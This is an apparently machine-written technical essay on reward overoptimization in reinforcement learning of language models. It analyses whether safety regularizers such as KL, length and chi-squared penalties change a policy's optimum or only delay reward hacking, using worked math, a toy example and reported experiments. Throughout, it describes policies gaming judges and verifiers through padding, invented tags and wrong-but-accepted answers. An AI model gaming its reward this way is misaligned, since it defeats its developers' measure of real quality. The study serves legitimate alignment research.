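# Testing whether a safety regularizer changes the optimum or merely delays overoptimization

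## Proxy rewards, regularizers and the question to be tested

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant or a problem solver. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Over many thousands of prompts, the updates move the policy toward whatever earns a high score.

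The score only stands in for what the developers want, and a policy can earn a high score by exploiting the score's flaws. A safety regularizer is a term that developers add to the training objective to prevent this. Adding one often makes a training run look healthier. This may be because training now favours a better policy, or because it has not reached the exploit yet.

### Training on a proxy reward

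The proxy reward is the number that training maximizes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a mathematical answer against a known solution or runs submitted code against tests. Developers can also prompt another language model to act as judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the rewards from all three sources as proxies for a true reward, which is the quality the designers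 want but the training algorithm cannot access.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, shows how little information the update contains. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If two responses are equally good and one scores higher because it is longer, the update favours the longer one.

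Length bias is a common example. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that average users tend to prefer long, complete answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy, and a reward model fitted to these preferences rewards length. This does little harm at first, since terse answers often improve as they get longer, but later the extra paragraphs raise the score without improving the answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gain that RLHF brings to chat models over supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. The bias is also hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it evaluated, and some models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity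 had acquired the opposite bias, scoring short wrong answers above correct ones.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Early in training, the policy's responses still resemble those the reward model was trained on, so the proxy is reasonably accurate and most changes that raise the score are real improvements. Later, the policy produces responses unlike any in the comparison data, and the proxy makes more mistakes. Training makes overrated responses more common and eliminates underrated ones, so the mistakes inflate the policy's score instead of cancelling out. Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality that reward was meant to measure.

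Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized policy also scores well on new prompts, as Lambert points out, but the proxy reward used to score it doesn't accurately measure the intended goal.

With a verifier that accepts or rejects, simple arithmetic describes the turn. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write p for the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up and pays no attention to q. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.2: correctness improves from 0.45 to 0.56. If p then climbs to 0.9 while q reaches 0.45, correctness drops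 to about 0.50, although the proxy reward has risen throughout. In continuous time, correctness falls whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt,

that is, whenever the loss from a worsening mix outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues also identify a feedback loop. Wrong but accepted responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so a growing share tends to speed its own growth, although other forces in training can reverse it.

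Ackermann and colleagues observed the pattern in small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was a correctness score from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that had the true answer in its prompt. Without a regularizer, the smaller policy's judge score rose steeply while its accuracy on test problems peaked early, and its responses filled with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A policy the same size as the judge fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9% afterwards. The same policy reached 72.9% when a rule-based check replaced the judge, again without a regularizer, so the problem was the judge's scoring.

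### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare training runs, researchers need a measure of how strongly each one has optimized the proxy. The number of training steps is a poor choice, because a step can be large or small. The usual measure is the distance from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the trained policy's own responses:

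KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A KL distance of zero means identical behaviour. At 10 nats, the trained policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under it as under the reference. In practice a program samples responses from the trained policy, adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens under both models and takes the difference. The word "distance" is loose, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, acknowledges, because exchanging the two policies changes the result. In the direction given here, the value becomes large when the trained policy often writes things that the reference would hardly ever write.

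Plotting true reward against such a measure gives an overoptimization curve. True reward is difficult to measure because human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaced the humans with a gold model, a fixed reward model whose scores count as the true reward in the experiment. The gold model labels the data for training a proxy reward model, the experimenters optimize against the proxy, and the gold model then scores the outcome.

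They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Although the model's parameters don't change, raising n increases the pressure on the proxy. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, the highest-scoring of two answers will tend to be slightly long, and the highest-scoring of a thousand may be very long. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning generally uses much more KL distance than best-of-n. Equal distances therefore need not mean equal pressure.

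Early stopping is the simplest defence against the downturn. Developers end training before it has fully optimized the proxy reward, ideally near the peak of the true reward. Because early stopping adds no term to the objective, it is the natural baseline for any regularizer. If a regularizer yields nothing better than an earlier checkpoint of the unregularized run, it has not changed what the proxy rewards.

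### Distance penalties and corrective terms

A regularized objective has the general form

maximize: average of [proxy reward − λ · c],

where c is the quantity to discourage and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. Regularizers differ in what they put in the place of c.

A distance penalty penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy in any direction. The standard example is the KL penalty, which makes the objective the average proxy reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β is the penalty coefficient. Lambert describes it as the most popular regularizer in RLHF implementations as of 2026. It can be used without knowing in advance how the policy will exploit the proxy reward, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A correct proof and a string of nonsense that fools the judge receive the same penalty if both were equally improbable under the reference policy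 and have become equally probable under the new one. The penalty limits the total amount of change, while the proxy reward determines which outputs become more probable.

A corrective term lowers the score of particular responses that the designers believe to be bad. For the length problem, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) used the reward model's score minus λ times the number of tokens divided by 100. Such a term encodes a belief about quality, in this case that the shorter of two responses with equal scores is better, and it helps to the extent that the belief is right.

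Their experiment also shows that such a term can have harmful side effects. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and kept a small KL penalty in every run. The length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on multiple-choice ones. In the runs with λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the shift came from the length penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler failure. When the penalty is added to the reward as a separate term, a very short answer reduces the penalty whether or not it is correct. In the paper's comparison, the policy's responses shortened rapidly and its task performance fell at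 every λ tested.

### Three possible effects

In the earlier example, the reward model gives too much reward for length. If a policy trained with a regularizer produces shorter and better answers than one trained without it, there are three possible explanations.

The term may have delayed overoptimization. In that case, the regularized policy follows the same curve as the unregularized one, but moves along it more slowly or stops sooner. At any given KL distance, the two policies have the same true reward. The regularized policy's answers are shorter because it has moved less far toward very long ones.

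The term may instead have changed the optimum, meaning the policy that maximizes the objective as written, penalties included. If the designers subtract only the bonus that the reward model wrongly gives for length, padding no longer increases the reward, and further training moves the policy toward answers of sensible length. The term is a real safeguard only if the new optimum is better than the old one. The length penalty used by Lamparth and colleagues changed what the objective rewarded, but it pushed the policy toward overconfidence.

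The term may instead have changed the path that training takes. Training starts from the reference policy and improves it by small local steps, and it might reach any of many policies with nearly the same proxy reward. A term can steer it toward one of them without changing the calculated optimum. Ackermann and colleagues give an example with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimum as one KL-penalized run with the coefficient β/i. In their summarization experiments, which used a gold model to measure true reward, no single run with a weaker penalty matched the true reward that the resets reached.

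The KL penalty does not fit neatly into this division. Strictly speaking, any β above zero changes the optimum, which becomes the reference policy reweighted toward high-scoring responses, and a run can settle there. But the unregularized run may have passed through an equally good policy on its way to the exploit. In that case the penalty has the same effect as stopping that run early, so it counts as a delay. Ackermann and colleagues remark that a KL penalty slows training in practice and may not improve performance, which suggests this second case. Whether the two objectives have different optima on paper therefore matters less than whether the regularized run reaches a policy that could not have been obtained by stopping the unregularized run earlier.

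### Why the difference matters

A regularizer that merely delays overoptimization protects against it only under the conditions tested. Suppose an unregularized run peaks in true reward at step 600 and has declined badly by step 1,000, while a penalized run moves at half the speed. At step 1,000 the penalty would seem to have prevented the decline, but by step 2,000 the penalized run would have declined just as far. A stronger optimizer, which makes more progress per step, would also bring the decline forward. A KL-penalized run that has settled at its optimum can withstand longer training, but reducing the coefficient β could still cause overoptimization. The penalty can also weaken when β is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by a constant at fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by that constant, so a new reward model with a wider range of scores weakens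 the penalty. If the regularizer has moved the optimum to a better policy, longer training and a stronger optimizer should help, although a smaller weight would still undo the correction. If it has changed the path of training, its effect is harder to predict because it depends on training details that another team may not reproduce.

Several recent large-scale recipes for training on verifiable rewards have dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, calls this common practice, citing GLM-4.5 and two other recipes, and says it allows less restricted updates without causing overoptimization or instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that a weak KL penalty or none can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets the KL coefficient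 to zero when training agents that act over many turns. According to Ackermann and colleagues, other developers have kept the penalty for stability. They warn that removing it invites reward hacking when a reward model or judge provides the score.

The claim in *Olmo 3* seems to conflict with the collapse to 1.9% on GSM8K, because a judge model scored general chat, which made up about a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model. But that judge had 32 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the failed run, and rule-based or test-based checks scored most of the other prompts. A more accurate proxy may have no exploit that the policy can reach, or the run may have ended before the policy found one. Olmo 3 did keep GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can usefully push the probabilities away from those of the policy that generated the samples. That policy is also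 updated during training, so clipping restrains each step but does not limit the total distance from the reference.

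## Calculating the optimum of a penalized objective

In a simplified model of training, one can calculate whether a term changes the optimum without training anything. One finds the policy that maximizes the objective with the term and the policy that maximizes it without the term, then compares their true rewards. The model treats a policy as a table with one row for each prompt and one entry for each possible response, and the entries in a row can be any probabilities that add up to one. Language models are more constrained than this, but the calculation still shows which policy the objective rewards most. If that policy is bad, the term can help only by delaying training or diverting it from that policy.

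### The KL-penalized optimum

Fix one prompt and write r(y) for the proxy reward of response y. The KL-penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

and the policy that maximizes it is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. A short proof appears in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β[log π\*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

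J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL distance in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only maximizer. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The formula applies to both human feedback and verifiable rewards because they differ only in the source of r (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

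The ratio of two responses shows what β does:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

If one response's proxy reward is β higher than another's, the optimum multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7. Only differences in proxy reward matter, so adding a constant to every response's reward has no effect. The optimum approaches the reference policy as β grows, and puts all its probability on the responses with the highest proxy reward as β shrinks towards zero.

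In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this interpretation, training can go wrong in two separate ways. The target distribution may misdescribe what the designers want, or training may fail to reach it. The calculation deals only with the target distribution, so it can't show whether training reaches it.

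### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary one has reference probability 0.89, proxy reward 0 and true reward 0. The good one has reference probability 0.10 and earns 1 on both measures. The exploit has reference probability 0.01, proxy reward 2 and true reward −1. The formula gives these optima:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
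|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.203 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.340 | 0.160 |
| 0.786 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.445 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 1.800 | −0.673 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.000 | −0.999 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then falls. At first the good response gains more probability than the exploit because it starts with ten times as much. But every reduction in β raises the exploit's odds relative to the good response, and the two are equally likely when exp(1/β) = 10, at a β of about 0.43. The average true reward is zero at that point and approaches −1 as β falls further.

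The average true reward is (10u − u²)/(89 + 10u + u²), where u = exp(1/β). It peaks where its derivative is zero, which gives 10u² + 89u − 445 = 0. The positive solution is u ≈ 3.57, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.786 and a true reward of about 0.167.

The best β nearly doubles the reference policy's true reward of 0.09, but the result is still far below the reward of 1 from always giving the good response. Even at that β, the policy gives the ordinary response about 65% of the time and the exploit nine times as often as the reference policy does.

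### Subtracting from the exploit's score

Suppose the designers add a corrective term that subtracts λ from the exploit's score, leaving 2 − λ. For small β, the optimum depends on which response scores highest. If λ is below 1, the exploit still scores highest, and the true reward tends to −1 as before. If λ is above 1, the good response scores highest, and the true reward tends to 1.

A correction that is slightly too weak can appear to work. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the optimum gives the good response 79% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.57, compared with −0.999 without the correction. An experimenter who tested only that β might conclude that the exploit was gone. With the same correction at β = 0.02, the optimum gives the exploit 94% of the time and has an average true reward of −0.87. The exploit still scores 0.1 higher than the good response, and any such lead dominates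 the optimum when β is small enough.

### Why a KL penalty resembles early stopping

The same model shows how a KL-penalized run relates to an unpenalized run that ends early. Suppose training follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change and not by how much its parameters change. Suppose also that the steps are tiny and that training uses exact averages in place of samples. For a policy stored as a table, the log-probability of each response then changes at a rate equal to its advantage:

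d log π(y)/dt = r(y) − (average r under π).

The average is the same for every response, so it only keeps the probabilities adding up to one. After time t, the unpenalized policy is

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + t · r(y) − constant.

With the penalty, the effective reward is r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Try a solution of the same form, log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + s · r(y) − constant, where s depends on time. It satisfies the equation if ds/dt = 1 − βs. Starting from s = 0, this gives

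s = (1 − exp(−βt))/β.

Both runs therefore pass through the same sequence of policies, indexed by a single number s. Without the penalty, s equals t and grows without limit, whereas with the penalty s grows ever more slowly toward 1/β, where the policy is the KL-penalized optimum. So the penalty changes only how quickly the run moves through these policies and where it ends.

In the example, the best policy on this path lies at s ≈ 1.27. The unpenalized run reaches it at time 1.27. A run with β = 0.25 reaches it at time 1.53, passes it, and settles at s = 4, where the true reward is −0.67. A run with β = 0.786 approaches the best policy without passing it. The penalty stops the run automatically, which is a practical advantage, but choosing β requires the same knowledge of true reward as choosing a stopping time.

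A corrective term generally changes the path of training. If the term subtracts λc(y) from the score, the policy moves along log π_ref(y) + s · [r(y) − λc(y)], which matches the old path only when c is a linear function of r. With λ = 1.5 on the exploit, the true reward eventually approaches 1. Early stopping cannot explain this improvement, because no checkpoint of the uncorrected run has a true reward above 0.167.

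### Where neural networks differ

The exact match with early stopping depends on assumptions that language models violate. The first is that each row of the table can change independently. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) note in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model uses the same parameters to respond to many prompts, so one update has to serve them all. An exploit that raises the reward on one prompt can therefore spread to others. Korbak and colleagues add that the model may be unable to represent the target distribution. The best policy under the penalized objective is then the representable one with the smallest KL distance to π\*, though the optimizer may not find it.

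The optimizer also affects the path that training takes. Ordinary gradient ascent on a table of softmax scores changes each response's score in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. At the start of the example, the exploit has about twice the advantage of the good response, but its score rises only about a fifth as fast because it is so rare. The policies no longer follow the path log π_ref + s · r, and a penalty can change the path as well as the timing. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, follow a different path again.

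Training can also differ from the calculation because of sampling. The formula gives every response its full weight, however rare, whereas a training run can reinforce only the responses it samples. A run may never sample an exploit whose reference probability is one in a billion, so the calculation may predict an exploit that a particular run does not find.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the strength of the penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups this amounts to multiplying β by that standard deviation. The penalty is then weaker on prompts where the scores vary little, and it weakens further as the policy concentrates on one response. Because the policy stops at different values of s on different prompts, the result may not match any single checkpoint of an unpenalized run. The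 derivation also assumes a fixed reference policy, so it no longer holds if the reference is reset during training.

If a KL-penalized run beats every checkpoint of a comparable unpenalized run, one of these departures from the model must be the cause, and the experimenter can look for it.

### When correct and hacked responses score the same

Many verifiers only accept or reject. A correct solution and a program that merely fools the tests then both score 1. For two responses with equal scores, the exponential in the ratio formula is 1, so

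π\*(hacked)/π\*(correct) = π_ref(hacked)/π_ref(correct)

at every β. In the three-response example, a correction of exactly λ = 1 creates such a tie. As β goes to zero, the good response and the exploit keep their reference ratio of ten to one, and the true reward tends to 9/11, or about 0.82. Changing β alters how often the policy gives an accepted response, but it has no effect on the mix of good and bad among them.

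In Moya and colleagues' account of verifier errors, correctness falls because wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones. In the idealized model, however, that share cannot grow on any single prompt. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, correctness on each prompt can only rise as β falls. A decline in a real run with such a verifier must come from something the model leaves out, such as shared parameters or chance in sampling.

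A small difference in reward can also break a tie. If a small formatting bonus gives the exploit a lead of 0.05 and β = 0.01, the exploit's odds are multiplied by about 148, going from one to ten to about fifteen to one.

When β is exactly 0, the optimum is no longer unique. Any mixture of the tied top-scoring responses earns the maximum proxy reward, including one made up entirely of hacks. So if developers drop the KL penalty and train on an accept-or-reject score, the path of training, rather than the objective, determines how often the policy hacks.

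### Shaping that never changes the optimum

Reinforcement learning has a well-known class of added reward terms that provably do not change the optimum. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide a learner towards a distant goal. Careless shaping can change what the learner does. In one example from the paper, the controller of a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a target but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles.

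Their remedy starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and Φ might estimate how promising a partial solution is. A step from state x to state x′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for a whole response add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(prompt), because everything in between cancels. If every final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. The ranking of policies stays as it was. The KL-penalized optimum also stays the same at every β, since a constant added to all scores cancels in the formula.

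Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

The condition on final states determines whether a length penalty changes the optimum. A penalty of λ per token is a corrective term that favours short responses. The potential Φ = −λ · (tokens so far), set to zero at the end, applies the same penalty during writing but cancels all of it when the response ends, so the optimum stays the same. If a run with this shaping term hacks less than a run without it, the term must have changed the speed or path of training. By the same proof, potential-based shaping cannot fix a proxy whose optimum is an exploit.

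### Errors with heavy tails

The scores in the example cannot exceed 2, but a reward model can produce a far larger range, and rare responses may receive extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether a KL penalty still protects the true reward in that case. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

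Their main construction takes a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t. Writing T(t) for the reference probability of a score above t, the cost in KL distance is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/T(t)].

If c = 10 and the tail is heavy, with T(t) = 1/t³, the policy can gain more than 10 units of proxy reward at t = 1,000 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires about 0.0003 nats. With the light tail T(t) = exp(−t), it requires about 10 nats however high the threshold t is.

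When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the closed-form solution, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum however large β is.

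Light tails can give the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward at the optimum grows without bound as β goes to zero. In the closed form, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so weakening the penalty selects for higher true reward. This argument requires Z to be finite at every β, which Gaussian tails guarantee but exponential ones do not.

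The three-response example gives the opposite answer because it violates independence. The proxy overrates only the worst of the three responses. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. The result can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes large random errors on responses between −1 and 1 and none elsewhere. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for them brings the average true reward back to zero.

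The heavy-tail result proves that catastrophic policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a training run would more likely raise the proxy reward and the KL distance together. The result also does not apply to bounded rewards, including those from any accept-or-reject verifier. It can hold only approximately for a model with a finite context, because such a model can write only finitely many responses.

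The reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored very highly. Outputting the best one they found 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and these were small models from 2023, so the finding may not carry over to other reward models.

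### A chi-squared penalty

Other distance penalties have other optima. Write w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared penalty charges for the square of the change in this ratio:

λ · ½ Σ π_ref(y) · [w(y) − 1]².

Setting the derivative of the penalized objective equal for all responses with positive probability gives

w(y) = max{0, 1 + [r(y) − μ]/λ},

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so a rare, high-scoring response gains much less. A low-scoring response can also lose all its probability, which never happens under a KL penalty.

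In the three-response example, the true reward of the chi-squared-penalized optimum peaks at λ = 0.12, where the policy gives the good response 83% of the time, the exploit 17% and the ordinary response never. Its average true reward is 0.67, compared with 0.167 for the best KL-penalized policy. The unpenalized run of the idealized model never passes through this chi-squared policy, so stopping that run early cannot produce it. Weakening the penalty still leads to the same endpoint, with all the probability on the exploit once λ falls to 0.01. The penalty does so well here because the exploit is rarer than the good response. If the good response were rarer, the penalty would hold it back instead.

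The chi-squared penalty also prevents the heavy-tail construction from working when the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. Raising the probability of extreme scores to c/t adds roughly (c/t)²/T(t) to the sum of squares. If T(t) = 1/t³, this term equals c²t, which grows with the threshold t instead of vanishing.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend the chi-squared penalty for a statistical reason. They study offline alignment, where a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. The data contain little information about responses that the reference policy rarely writes, and Huang and colleagues argue that KL distance penalizes moving towards them too weakly. They prove that, with the chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends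 on how well the data cover that policy, rather than every candidate policy.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm combines the two penalties. With weight λ on the chi-squared part and β on the KL part, the optimum satisfies λw(y) + β log w(y) = r(y) − constant. The linear term restrains large increases in probability, while the logarithm keeps every probability above zero. Their guarantee covers errors caused by too few comparisons. They take the true reward to be whatever function generated the annotators' preferences, so if annotators prefer padded answers, padding counts as quality in their theory. Experiments with the penalty belong with the tests that vary its weight.

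### Checking that the code applies the penalty

All of these calculations assume that training follows the gradient of the objective as written. Common implementations of the KL penalty do not. A program can estimate the KL distance from samples in several ways. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response or token, the usual estimators are

k1 = −log ρ, k2 = ½(log ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

k1 and k3 both give the correct KL distance when averaged over samples from the current policy, and k3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the KL distance, and an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. The gradient also depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number or adds it to the loss and differentiates it. In the second case, automatic differentiation does not account for how changing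 the policy changes which responses it samples.

The clearest failure is using k1 in the loss. Its gradient is the gradient of log π(y), since the reference policy does not depend on the parameters. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities add up to one. The program can therefore display an accurate KL distance while applying no penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirms this with a 1.5-billion-parameter math model at β = 0.5, where the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty. The paper also proves that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss both give the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

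Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with four combinations:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
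| k3 in the loss | Gradient of a different penalty | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

The last row matters most because GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward instead improved results by about 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, both in relative terms. For the Llama model, the larger gain was in math.

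Vojnovic and Yun worked out which penalty k3 in the loss really applies. Its gradient matches that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the same distance with the two policies exchanged. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result and calls this the forward KL. A correct KL penalty pulls an overused response back with a force proportional to log(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as the response becomes more common. With k3 in the loss, the force is 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. For a response that has become 1,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, the two forces are 6.9 and 0.999. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training settles where

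π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − [r(y) − average r]/β),

which is a different policy from the exponential formula's.

The difference can be large. In the three-response example with β = 0.786, the correct penalty gives a true reward of 0.167. With k3 in the loss, the same β produces a policy that gives the exploit 58% of the time and has a true reward of about −0.50, and no other value of β raises the true reward above about 0.11. An experimenter who compared such a run with the formula for the KL-penalized optimum would blame the penalty for a result caused by an error in its implementation.

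*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) offers a simple fix, which is to report the value of k3 but use the gradient of k2. This gradient is correct only when the samples come from the current policy. Many training systems reuse samples from slightly older versions of the policy, and Liu and colleagues found that implementations with the estimator in the loss usually omit the reweighting that would correct for this.

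Developers can test their code on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Shah and colleagues tested gradient estimates on a toy model of binary sequences whose KL distance has a known formula, and only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. Developers can also use the three-response example. With β = 0.786 and reward standardization switched off, a correct implementation should settle near 65% ordinary, 26% good and 9% exploit. A result near 35% ordinary, 8% good and 58% exploit suggests that the code uses k3 in the loss. A policy that keeps moving towards the exploit suggests that the penalty has no effect.

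## Why the test needs a measure of correctness from outside training

The three-response example listed the true reward of every response, which a real training run does not produce. A real run logs the proxy reward, the KL distance, the loss and the sampled responses, and all of these can look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, using a verifier that accepted the right product and some planted wrong answers. One wrong answer passed on every prompt, while others passed on one prompt each. They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed the answer that passed everywhere, and the other removed the scattered ones. The verifier reward ended at 0.973 or higher after both repairs, but true accuracy was better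 after the first, by 38 percentage points at the higher of two learning rates and by 8 points at the lower.

Much of the larger gap arises because updates on different prompts change the same parameters. A wrong answer that passes on every prompt gains probability from every update, while one that passes on a single prompt loses probability from updates on all the others. The model is tiny and the errors were planted, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger systems, but no one would have noticed the worse run from the reward curve.

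### How the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues sort responses into correct, hacked (wrong but accepted) and rejected, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. The probability of acceptance is then p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = p_H/p. Correctness falls when q grows fast enough to outweigh the gain from rising acceptance, so whether this happens depends on what makes q grow.

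Their answer uses the log-odds z = log(p_H/p_G), which rise and fall with q. Let v_G, v_H and v_N be the gradients of the three groups' log-probabilities. Each is the direction in parameter space that raises its group's log-probability fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the verifier reward in tiny steps, then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + q · ‖v_H − v_G‖²].

The second term in the brackets, the hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, which produces the feedback loop described earlier. The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, if most rejected answers are badly formatted and the hacks have the neatest formatting, learning to format well helps hacks more than correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, in which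 case it opposes the hack bias.

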